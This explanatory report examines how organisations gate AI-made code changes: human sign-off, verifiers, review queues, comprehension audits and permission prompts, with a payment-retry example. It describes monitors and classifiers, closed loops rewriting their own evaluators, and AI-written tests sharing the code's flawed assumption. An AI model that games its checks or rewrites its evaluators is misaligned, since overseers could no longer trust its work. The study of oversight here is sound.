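# Human sign-off and automated verification of changes made by AI systems

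## Changes, gates and three ways to decide

Since the 1970s, many organisations that build software have had a second person read new code before it goes into use, a practice called code review. This works when people write code at roughly the speed at which others can read it. AI systems have upset that balance by writing code, editing settings and revising the instructions of other AI systems in minutes. Someone or something must still decide which of these changes take effect.

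The largest developers publish figures on how much of their code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's stock-market prospectus credits its Claude models with more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Both figures are self-reported. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could mean one line or a whole set of edits, and that Anthropic concedes no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

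A broader sample gives a much lower number, though it was counted differently. In a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies, Fiona Chen and James Stratton attributed 10.8% of requests to merge code to AI agents as of March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. A request that a person opens after an assistant has written most of the code may count as the person's, so this figure does not necessarily contradict the higher ones.

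### What counts as a change

A change is any edit that an AI system proposes or makes to code, configuration, data, a live system, or an AI agent's own prompt, tools or weights. Configuration means settings, such as how long a service waits for a reply. Changes to a live system include restarting a server or sending a payment. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it reads the state of its surroundings, chooses an action such as running a program, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "harness" for everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools and memory. Both people and the agent can inspect and edit the harness. Unlike a revised answer, which disappears when the session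 ends, edits to the harness accumulate. A mistake there can therefore affect every later change the agent proposes, and a company that examines only its product code will miss it.

### One change from proposal to rollback

Suppose an online shop loses sales to failed payments and asks an AI agent to fix them. The shop's payment service sends each charge to a card processor, an outside company that debits the customer's card, and waits for a reply. When no reply arrives, the service records a failure. The agent rewrites the service to retry a failed charge three times.

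The flaw lies in the word "failed", because a missing reply has two possible causes. The request may never have reached the processor, in which case a retry is harmless. Or the processor may have debited the card and its reply was lost on the way back, in which case a retry charges the customer twice. The payment service receives no reply either way. The agent's version lacks the standard remedy, an idempotency key, which is a unique label that the service attaches to every attempt at the same charge. If the processor has already handled that label, it returns the earlier result without debiting the card again.

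The agent works on a separate copy of the code, so at first nothing it writes can reach a customer. When it finishes, software compares the two copies and produces a diff, the record of what the change adds and removes. Here that might be a dozen lines, most of them a loop around the old instruction to charge the card. The agent then opens a pull request, which asks to merge the diff into the shared code. (Some platforms call it a merge request.)

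Opening the request starts automated checks. A server builds the program and runs the test suite, small programs that call the service and compare its results with the expected ones. Some companies add an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the change and comments on it or decides whether to accept it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated Claude reviewer that looks for bugs, security flaws and other defects in proposed changes before they can merge.

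The change has now reached a gate, the point at which a person or a procedure admits it, rejects it or passes it to someone else. If it gets through, the platform merges the diff, and other engineers and agents begin to build on it. The change doesn't affect customers until release, when the shop installs the new version on the servers that handle real payments. Careful teams install it on a few servers first and watch the error rates. Each of these steps can have its own gate, where a different person or procedure decides.

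If trouble appears, the team can perform a rollback, which restores the previous version. This removes the retry loop, perhaps within minutes, but someone still has to find and refund the customers who paid twice. How much work that takes depends on how long the fault went unnoticed. Double charges can go unnoticed for some time because they look like successful sales to the shop.

### Approving a diff and approving a command

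Some changes never pass through a pull request. An agent working on a computer issues commands to delete a folder, install a package or update rows in a database. Many coding tools pause before such a command to ask the user's permission. The user then approves an action that often takes effect immediately, whereas someone reviewing a diff approves text that will take effect later.

The payment problem also has a version of this kind. While investigating, the agent might ask to run a script that resends yesterday's charges recorded as failed to the real processor, even though some of them had succeeded. If the user approves, those customers are charged twice as soon as the script runs, and no test suite or staged release can catch the mistake first.

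The two approvals also make different demands on the person. A reviewer sees finished work and can take a day to review it. A user at a permission prompt sees one step of an unfinished plan and has to guess the rest while the agent waits. A single task may produce one pull request and dozens of prompts. Evidence about one kind of approval may not apply to the other, because the number of bugs reviewers find in diffs measures how well people read code, while how often users click "allow" depends more on how long their attention lasts.

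### Three arrangements

The oldest arrangement is human sign-off, which requires a named person to approve each change before it takes effect. Google appears to work this way. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Pichai describing that 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", though the phrase leaves open how closely the engineers read the code. Sign-off is useful because a reviewer can object on grounds that nobody wrote down in advance. For example, a reviewer who once spent a week refunding double charges will be suspicious of a retry loop even if it passes the tests. But sign-off takes reviewers' time, and the queue of changes awaiting approval grows as agents write more.

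An organisation can instead let a verifier decide. A verifier here is any automated procedure that judges a change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a model that estimates risk, or an AI reviewer with the power to admit changes. Chen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for procedures with a guarantee of soundness, and call the others, including language models, "judges". They find large differences in reliability and rank formal checkers highest, because these cannot accept a false proof. Tests come next, "reliable but incomplete", followed by learned judges and then a model's confidence in its own work. In the literature they survey, the systems that improved most tended to rely on signals ranked near the top, which they present as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

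Under the remaining arrangement, people maintain the evaluation function and the verifier applies it. The evaluation function consists of the criteria, weights, vetoes and threshold by which a verifier turns a change into a verdict. Every verifier has one, even if nobody has written it down. In an ordinary test suite it is crude, since each test works as a veto. A richer function might admit a change only if no veto applies and

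w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ t

where each s is a score between 0 and 1 on one criterion, each w is the weight of that criterion, the weights add up to 1, and t is the threshold. Take some invented numbers. The shop gives test results a weight of 0.5, an AI reviewer's rating 0.3 and the smallness of the change 0.2, and sets the threshold at 0.85. The retry change scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9 on these, which comes to 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.92, and the verifier admits it.

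After the first complaints, the payments team could reject the change by hand, which would deal with only that change. Or it could add a veto against any change that can send a second charge for the same order without an idempotency key. If another agent then made the same mistake, the gate would reject its change however high the score, and no person would need to notice the error. The veto works only if the verifier can detect a missing key.

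The last two arrangements differ in what people do after they install the verifier. If a team trusts a test suite without checking its verdicts, it has handed over the decision. The team still governs the decision if it reads a sample of the verdicts, looks for wrong ones and amends the criteria, even though it may never open most of the changes.

### In the loop, on the loop and closed

Discussions of AI oversight often use a different set of terms, which describe people's role in an automated process. Chen and colleagues define them for systems that take part in their own improvement, and the definitions fit other changes equally well. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automated source such as a test run or a proof checker marks changes as good, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates,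 validates and applies its own changes without human review.

Human sign-off is the human-in-the-loop case. When a verifier decides, the loop is closed if its verdict puts the change straight into use, and a human is on the loop if people audit the results and control release. These terms describe a single gate better than a whole company, since a company can let a verifier approve merges but still require human sign-off before release.

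Some companies combine human and AI review. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders. According to Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Inc. Russia reports that 82% in the same survey said staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand. The two shares total well over 100%, so many respondents must work where both happen. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat its numbers as rough.

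Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification has no separate place for maintaining the evaluation function. It records who checks a change against the current criterion, but not whether that criterion is still the right one. They consider this a serious omission, because a loop can be honest and stable while pursuing a goal that is no longer worth pursuing, and someone can detect this only from a standpoint outside the loop's own criteria. In the double-charge example, if the shop had set its verifier to reward completed charges, the retry change would have scored very well because the duplicates would have counted too, and more checking against that criterion would only have confirmed the result.

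Nearly all the papers in the survey describe systems with a human on the loop. Closed loops are rare, and the authors think the most dangerous are those that also rewrite their own evaluators. The survey covers published research, which one annotator sorted largely with keyword rules, and the authors warn that they can see practice inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish.

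### Two kinds of error

The person or system deciding at a gate can make a false admit, which is an error that lets a bad change through, or a false reject, which is an error that stops a good one.

| | The change is good | The change is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate admits it** | Correct: the improvement takes effect | False admit: the shop releases the retry loop without a key, and some customers pay twice |
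| **The gate rejects it** | False reject: the shop turns away a retry loop with a proper key, and payments go on failing | Correct: the agent has to add a key |

A false admit often does more harm than a false reject, partly because it is harder to notice. Whoever submitted a rejected change learns of the rejection at once and can argue, repair or resubmit, so the usual loss is some work and some delay. Nobody is alerted to a false admit, so the harm grows until someone finds the fault, and rollback may not undo it. However, a wrong word on a help page does little harm, and holding up such edits for a day may do more harm than the errors the gate stops. A false reject can also be the worse mistake when the change repairs a security hole that attackers are already using.

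Most gates can admit fewer bad changes by rejecting more good ones, or the reverse, and the better setting depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 changes are bad. A lenient gate admits 4 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 good ones. A strict gate admits 2 bad changes and wrongly rejects 196 good ones. If a false reject wastes one hour of work and a false admit wastes 100, the lenient gate loses 449 hours and the strict gate 396. If a false admit wastes 20 hours instead, the lenient gate loses 129 hours and the strict gate 236. The losses are equal when a false admit wastes about 74 times as many hours as a false reject. The actual ratio may well be higher than that for a payment service and far lower for a help page, which is an argument against using one setting for every change in a company.

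A simple count of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a gate. With the same numbers, a gate that admitted everything would be right 980 times in 1,000, more often than either gate above, but would stop no bad changes. Its verifier strength, a measure of how closely a verifier's verdicts agree with those of a trusted reference, would be zero.

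## What a human reviewer contributes

Human sign-off prevents a false admit only when the reviewer knows or checks something that the automated checks missed. For example, the retry change from the online shop can pass every automated check, but a reviewer needs only one piece of knowledge to see what is wrong with it.

### A review in six steps

A competent review has six steps, although reviewers often go back and forth between them. It starts with the intent of the change. The agent's description of the retry loop matches what the shop asked for, but the reviewer should still restate the goal in terms of what the shop and its customers want, which is exactly one charge for each order. With that goal in mind, the reviewer asks which events the service records as failures. A reviewer who learns that a missing reply counts as a failure, and who knows that the processor may have debited the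 card anyway, can already see that a retry might charge the customer twice.

The second step is to read the diff. The dozen lines look correct, since the loop stops after a success and gives up after the third retry. But something is missing, and a diff includes little of the code around a change. To find out whether the request to the processor includes an idempotency key, the reviewer has to open the function that sends it. Reviewers have little reason to do that unless they already suspect that a repeated charge is dangerous.

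The reviewer then runs the new version, typically against a simulated card processor. If the simulator refuses the first attempt and accepts the second, the service records one payment and appears to work. To expose the fault, the reviewer has to make the simulator debit the card and then drop its reply. The service tries again, and the simulator's records show two charges for one order.

A reviewer who inspects the tests asks whether they would fail if the code were wrong. Suppose the agent wrote a test in which the simulator does nothing and sends no reply, then checked that a retry completes the payment. The test passes because it shares the code's mistaken assumption that no reply means no debit. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that AI-generated tests can have this flaw. A better test would drop the reply after a successful debit, then count the debits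 after the retry.

To judge whether the change fits the rest of the system, the reviewer has to look beyond the files in the diff. A nightly job may already resend failed charges, so one order could now go through two sets of retries. The agent may have overlooked a shared function that the refund code uses to attach a key to every request. The reviewer also considers how long the customer might wait. If the service allows ten seconds for each reply, one attempt and three retries can take forty seconds.

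Finally, the reviewer accepts responsibility by approving the change under their own name. A reviewer who expects a call if the change causes duplicate charges has a reason to do the earlier steps properly, though the approval itself catches no bugs. Approval ought to mean that the reviewer can explain why the change is safe and will help fix it if it isn't.

Any of the first five steps could expose the double charge, but each depends on the reviewer knowing that a charge can succeed even if the reply never arrives. A reviewer who doesn't know this can work through all five carefully and still approve the change. Seniority is only a rough guide to who knows it, since a junior engineer on the payments team may know it when a senior engineer who has always worked on the search page does not.

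### The jobs a signature does

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance as purposes of review, alongside finding defects. For a company deciding what to automate, it helps to separate four jobs: finding defects, judging whether the change was wanted, spreading knowledge, and establishing who is accountable.

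A verifier can in principle find any defect that someone can describe precisely enough to check. Once the payments team has written a test for lost replies, a server can run it on every later change. Thinking of the case to test is harder. People have usually done that, though an AI reviewer may manage it too.

Judging whether a change was wanted is harder to hand over to a verifier. A verifier that compared the retry loop with the written request would pass it, because the shop asked for fewer failed payments. But the shop may not want automatic retries at all, for example if its payment processor charges for each attempt or treats rapid repeats as a sign of fraud. For similar reasons, maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, sometimes reject patches that pass every test. A verifier can apply such preferences once the shop has written them down. Someone with authority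 over the product still has to decide what they are, and people often discover a preference only when they see a change that violates it.

Spreading knowledge has to involve people, since the goal is for them to learn how the system works. A verifier's summary helps only if an engineer reads it, but the engineer can do so after the change takes effect. A colleague learns as much about the payment service by studying the retry code the day after its release as the day before.

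Accountability also stays with people, because nobody can discipline or sue a test suite. Yet a company can assign accountability without requiring sign-off on each change. It can make one engineer accountable for everything that reaches the payment service, or make the people who set the verifier's criteria accountable for the changes it approves. The drawback is that a person may then be accountable for code they have never read, and may struggle to fix it quickly.

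### What the law asks for

Neither the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the EU AI Act requires a person to approve each change to software, though companies may keep such approvals because they believe the law demands them. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, requires the management of a listed company to maintain adequate internal controls over financial reporting and to assess them every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also attest to that assessment. The section doesn't mention software, but Auditing Standard 2201 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates these auditors, refers to general controls over program changes. A company whose payment service feeds its accounts therefore has to control who can change that service and how. Many choose to do so by having someone other than the author approve each change. Article 14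 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

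### What reviewers report doing

Rahman and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan asked software practitioners how they review pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. They report the results in two papers from October 2026, the second of which is *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Both papers appear to draw on a single survey. Each is based on 239 responses from 31 countries, kept from 261 received, and the respondents' experience and the ethics approval number are identical. The second paper therefore adds questions, but its agreement with the first is not independent confirmation.

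The team recruited respondents from projects known to receive agent-written pull requests, from other established open-source projects and through LinkedIn. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matched questions about the two kinds of pull request. The last row of the table covers refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

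| Share of respondents who reported this | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justifies approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block approval when they can't verify some part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
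| Unclear ownership is a main reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| They would probably accept a refactoring that passes automated checks, without further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests to check difficult logic in AI-written changes (65.0%) than in others (52.1%). But they were less willing to approve AI-written changes because the tests passed, which makes sense if the same agent wrote the tests and the code. They relied on their own reasoning instead, which takes more of a reviewer's time. Among the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, the most common theme was missing project context (40.5%), such as undocumented constraints. The lost-reply problem could easily be one of those constraints.

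The answers also suggest that review spreads less knowledge when an AI wrote the code, even though a person still signs off. When respondents ranked eight activities by the time they take, running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes and writing feedback ranked lower. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 54 of the 195 people who gave substantive answers about communication described a more transactional tone, with less mentoring. This is understandable, because feedback written on an agent's pull request may teach nobody if the person who submitted it doesn't read it.

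On accountability, about twice as many respondents valued having someone state that they could explain and maintain the change when AI wrote it (33.9%) as when a human did (16.3%). Similar shares valued a named maintenance owner for AI-written changes (12.6%) and human-written ones (13.8%). A company that assigns each service to an owner who never reads the code would provide a named owner, but not someone who can explain and maintain the change.

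These are reports of what people think they do. Each question about human-written changes came right before the matching question about AI, which may have encouraged respondents to draw a contrast. For the last row of the table, the AI version of the question also put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat those differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. Open-source volunteers may also differ from reviewers inside companies.

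Reviewers who say they are stricter with AI-written code do not necessarily catch more of its faults. In an experiment described by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept revisions to code, and varied whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. The task was narrower than a full review, so the survey's findings may still hold for ordinary work.

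Records of actual reviews are also hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues studied public projects on the code-sharing platform GitHub and found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the roughly 14% found for human-written pull requests. The researchers also found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the task. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

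Agarwal and colleagues find that independent review is either more or less common for agent-written changes than for human-written ones, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. In the shop's case, an engineer who asked the agent for retries and then approved the loop would be seeing the code for the first time and might find a bug in it, but would be poorly placed to notice that the request did not distinguish a refused charge from a lost reply.

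### The disputed rule at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon seemed to have responded to faulty changes with a stricter form of human sign-off. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that its retail site had four serious incidents in a week, including an outage of about six hours that kept customers from checking out. The Financial Times saw an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's main claim, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes. The newspaper's text, as reposted by SoylentNews, attributes the rule to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure.

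Amazon denied that such a rule existed, telling Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In a statement that *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to 11 March, Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. The company did confirm that in one of the incidents, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had since updated its internal guidance.

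Other leaked documents describe a broader measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a temporary reset for roughly 335 critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. As described, the measure applies to changes according to which system they affect, whether or not AI helped write them. That is consistent with Amazon's denial that it had a rule aimed at engineers who use AI, but it doesn't explain why the Financial Times reported one.

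In October 2026 Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) emphasizes the outcome of the work over the choice of tools. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes a guideline that values results for customers above how much AI an engineer uses.

Even if the reported rule had been in force, it might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool. A senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki page was out of date. The change might also never have reached that engineer, because someone who takes advice from an AI tool but writes the code or types the command personally may not think of the result as AI-assisted.

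## Why approving every change stops working

A rule that a person must approve every change is limited by reviewers' time and attention. Agents can produce more work than reviewers have time to check, and someone who has time to look at every request may still stop noticing what is in it. Adding reviewers can relieve a shortage of time, but it does little to stop a person from approving out of habit.

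### When the queue stops emptying

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on their load:

load = (changes per day × minutes per change) ÷ reviewer minutes available per day

In an invented example, the online shop has three engineers who each review changes for two hours a day, or 360 minutes in total. Fifteen changes a day at 20 minutes each need 300 minutes, so the load is 0.83 and the engineers keep up. Then they start using agents and submit 24 changes a day, which need 480 minutes and raise the load to 1.33. The engineers finish 18 changes a day and leave six, so 120 changes are waiting after 20 working days and 360 after 60. A change submitted on the sixtieth day waits another 20 working days for review.

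The queue can grow without limit, because a longer queue doesn't slow the agents or speed up the reviewers. Reviewers could shorten it by working overtime for a weekend, but on Monday it would start growing by six changes a day again.

Waits become long even before the load reaches one, because changes arrive in bursts and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average wait is load ÷ (1 − load) times the length of an average review. The average wait is therefore four review lengths at a load of 0.8 and nineteen at 0.95, so a team that plans to use all its reviewing time will have long delays.

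Hiring adds review work as well as reviewers, because most developers both write and review changes. Each of the shop's engineers submits eight changes a day, which take 160 minutes to review, but spends only 120 minutes a day reviewing. The load, which is the review time needed divided by the review time available, is 1.33 whether the team has three such engineers or thirty. It falls only if people review for longer, submit fewer changes, spend less time reviewing each change, or let some changes through without human review.

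### A year of growth at Meta

Meta has published some of the figures needed for the formula. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average size of a change that people merged grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in what the company calls significant lines of code. The number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Multiplying the two gives 2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1, so each developer produced roughly three times as many lines as a year earlier. The product is approximate because the two figures may not cover exactly the same changes.

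How much this adds to the load depends on whether review time grows with the size of a change. If each change takes about as long to review as before, the load rises by about half, and a team that started at 0.5 would end up at a comfortable 0.76. If review time grows in proportion to the number of lines, the load about triples, and the same team would end up at 1.55, which it can't sustain. The actual increase is probably somewhere in between. Five hundred lines of routine tests can take less thought than the dozen lines of the shop's retry loop, but a reviewer still has to look at them to know that they are routine.

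Adams and colleagues also write that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, without giving the figure, and that some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. We would expect both where the load has gone above one. They use these trends to justify building a system that merges some low-risk changes without human review, so they had a reason to emphasize them.

### What one company did with the overflow

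A more detailed record comes from a business software company with several hundred engineers, whose name the researchers withhold. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. (IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* describes the work as research from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It is the same study, so the two do not confirm each other.)

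The company reached its goal, but only in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. (Meta's figure is also 3.1 by coincidence, but it counts lines per developer.) The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

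| Share of pull requests that received | Before the surge | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. About 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with 32%, or roughly 99, of the 310, so the number without review grew about ninefold.

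Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of detailed review to give. By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests that drew a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

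Waiting times followed a similar course. He and colleagues measured the time from the first saved edit to the merge. The threshold for the slowest tenth of all merged requests peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For requests that received a commented human review, the same threshold rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall threshold fell because fewer changes joined this slower queue. Near the end of the period, the company had also begun to let an AI reviewer approve some requests automatically.

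The same paper provides the strongest evidence against these worries. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes. Those who submitted AI-written requests opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features by almost the same margin, which suggests that they were busier rather than repairing more damage. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The shop's double charges, for example, would not count as a revert until someone noticed them and undid the change. The paper also covers only one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools and a public target for merged requests, so other companies may have responded differently.

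### Reviewed, but in less detail

Open-source AI projects kept up their review rates much better. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined merged pull requests in 2,135 public repositories (shared stores of code) belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They identified AI-written requests by the traces that coding tools leave, such as a signature in the record of an edit. Many tools leave no traces, so the group without them must include some AI-written code.

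In June 2026, a person other than the author had reviewed 78.8% of merged requests without AI traces, about the same share as in early 2024. The share for requests with traces was 71.2%. When Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of requests, both shares are about 78%.

Forty-two accounts had at least 300 merged pull requests in one of the quarters studied. The share of their work that humans reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 19.8% in June 2026. But in repositories that were active in every quarter, the latest figure was 43.6%, so much of the drop reflects which projects joined the sample. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone and do not claim that AI wrote their code.

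The results may differ from those at He and colleagues' company partly because a volunteer project can let requests wait or reject them. Based on the paper's totals, the share of requests that the repositories merged within eight weeks fell from 75% for those received in early 2024 to 57% for those received in the second quarter of 2026. The mix of repositories changed over that period, so this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with surplus requests staying unmerged instead of being merged without review.

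The number of comments per line did decline almost everywhere. By June 2026, human reviewers left 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on requests without AI traces, and 36% as many on requests with them. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a possible sign of reduced attention, but their monthly counts allow a milder interpretation. In the group without traces, the average reviewed request grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per request fell from roughly 1.4 to 1.1. Most of the fall per line therefore comes from longer requests, which again looks like roughly constant effort spread over more code.

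### Auditing what people understand

If people can't read every change, an organisation can at least test whether they still understand what they are building. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits of the leading AI companies. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a change to how a model is trained. It may consist of hundreds of saved edits spread over many pull requests. The people responsible for it then explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, called at short notice so that they have little time to study. They can use software to find and display the work, but they can't ask an AI assistant for answers.

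The auditors expect the team to have a thorough understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the process behind it, and to be reasonably familiar with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each question. The outcome is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

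A fictional example in the paper shows what such a meeting might uncover. A team's system runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team leader says that the system ignores experiments that stop early. A colleague, asked to show where this happens, finds that the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished experiment could win. Every pull request had passed review, and every automated check had passed.

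Auditing a random sample of contributions takes less time than auditing all of them. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but likely to miss an isolated case, unless the auditors have some clue about where to look. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the time to introduce the auditors to the company.

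An audit doesn't replace the decision to approve or reject a change. It may take place long after the change has taken effect, and it deliberately tests understanding instead of correctness. In another of the paper's examples, a team passes despite a flawed analysis because it could reason about the flaw when asked. No one has piloted the scheme yet, so its costs and benefits are estimates. The scheme is appealing because it directly tests whether a responsible person knows what the change does, while sign-off only implies that they do.

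### Why attention fades

Reviewers can always bring the load back below one by spending less time on each change. If the shop's engineers give each of the 24 daily changes 12 minutes instead of 20, the load falls to 0.8 and the backlog clears. The records will then show that a person approved every change promptly, but not whether anyone opened the function that sends the charge to the card processor.

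Even without time pressure, people become less careful when they supervise a system that is usually right. One form of this is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it properly, even when contrary evidence is available. In experiments by Mosier and colleagues in 1996, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite these experiments in support of their audits.

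Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless requests. It comes from the number and sameness of the requests, so it can affect even someone who doesn't trust the agent, unlike automation bias, which depends on trust. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about AI agents' permission requests. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a user may have clicked "allow" ten times out of weariness.

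Careful people drift into approving prompts without reading them because each harmless prompt makes reading seem less necessary. Suppose that one prompt in 500 is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. Reading all 500 then takes nearly three hours and finds one bad command. Someone who approves them all unread is right 499 times and, on most days, experiences no ill effects.

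Many approval prompts are hard to judge even when the user reads them. The command `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 incident reports. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files (some cases involved both).

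Those 80 cases suggest that people often respond to too many prompts by switching them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. A policy can therefore require approval of every action even though many users no longer follow it.

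### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic also tested what happens when the prompts stay on. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

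The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of its classifier, an AI model that judges each command before it runs and forms the core of the product's "auto mode". The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. From these numbers one can fill in the rest:

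| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier both caught 137 commands, and neither caught 110. Requiring a tester's approval on top of the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did worse on the 116 commands that the classifier missed than they did overall. They stopped six of those, but would have stopped about 16 at their overall rate. Perhaps those commands looked harmless to anyone who could see only the text.

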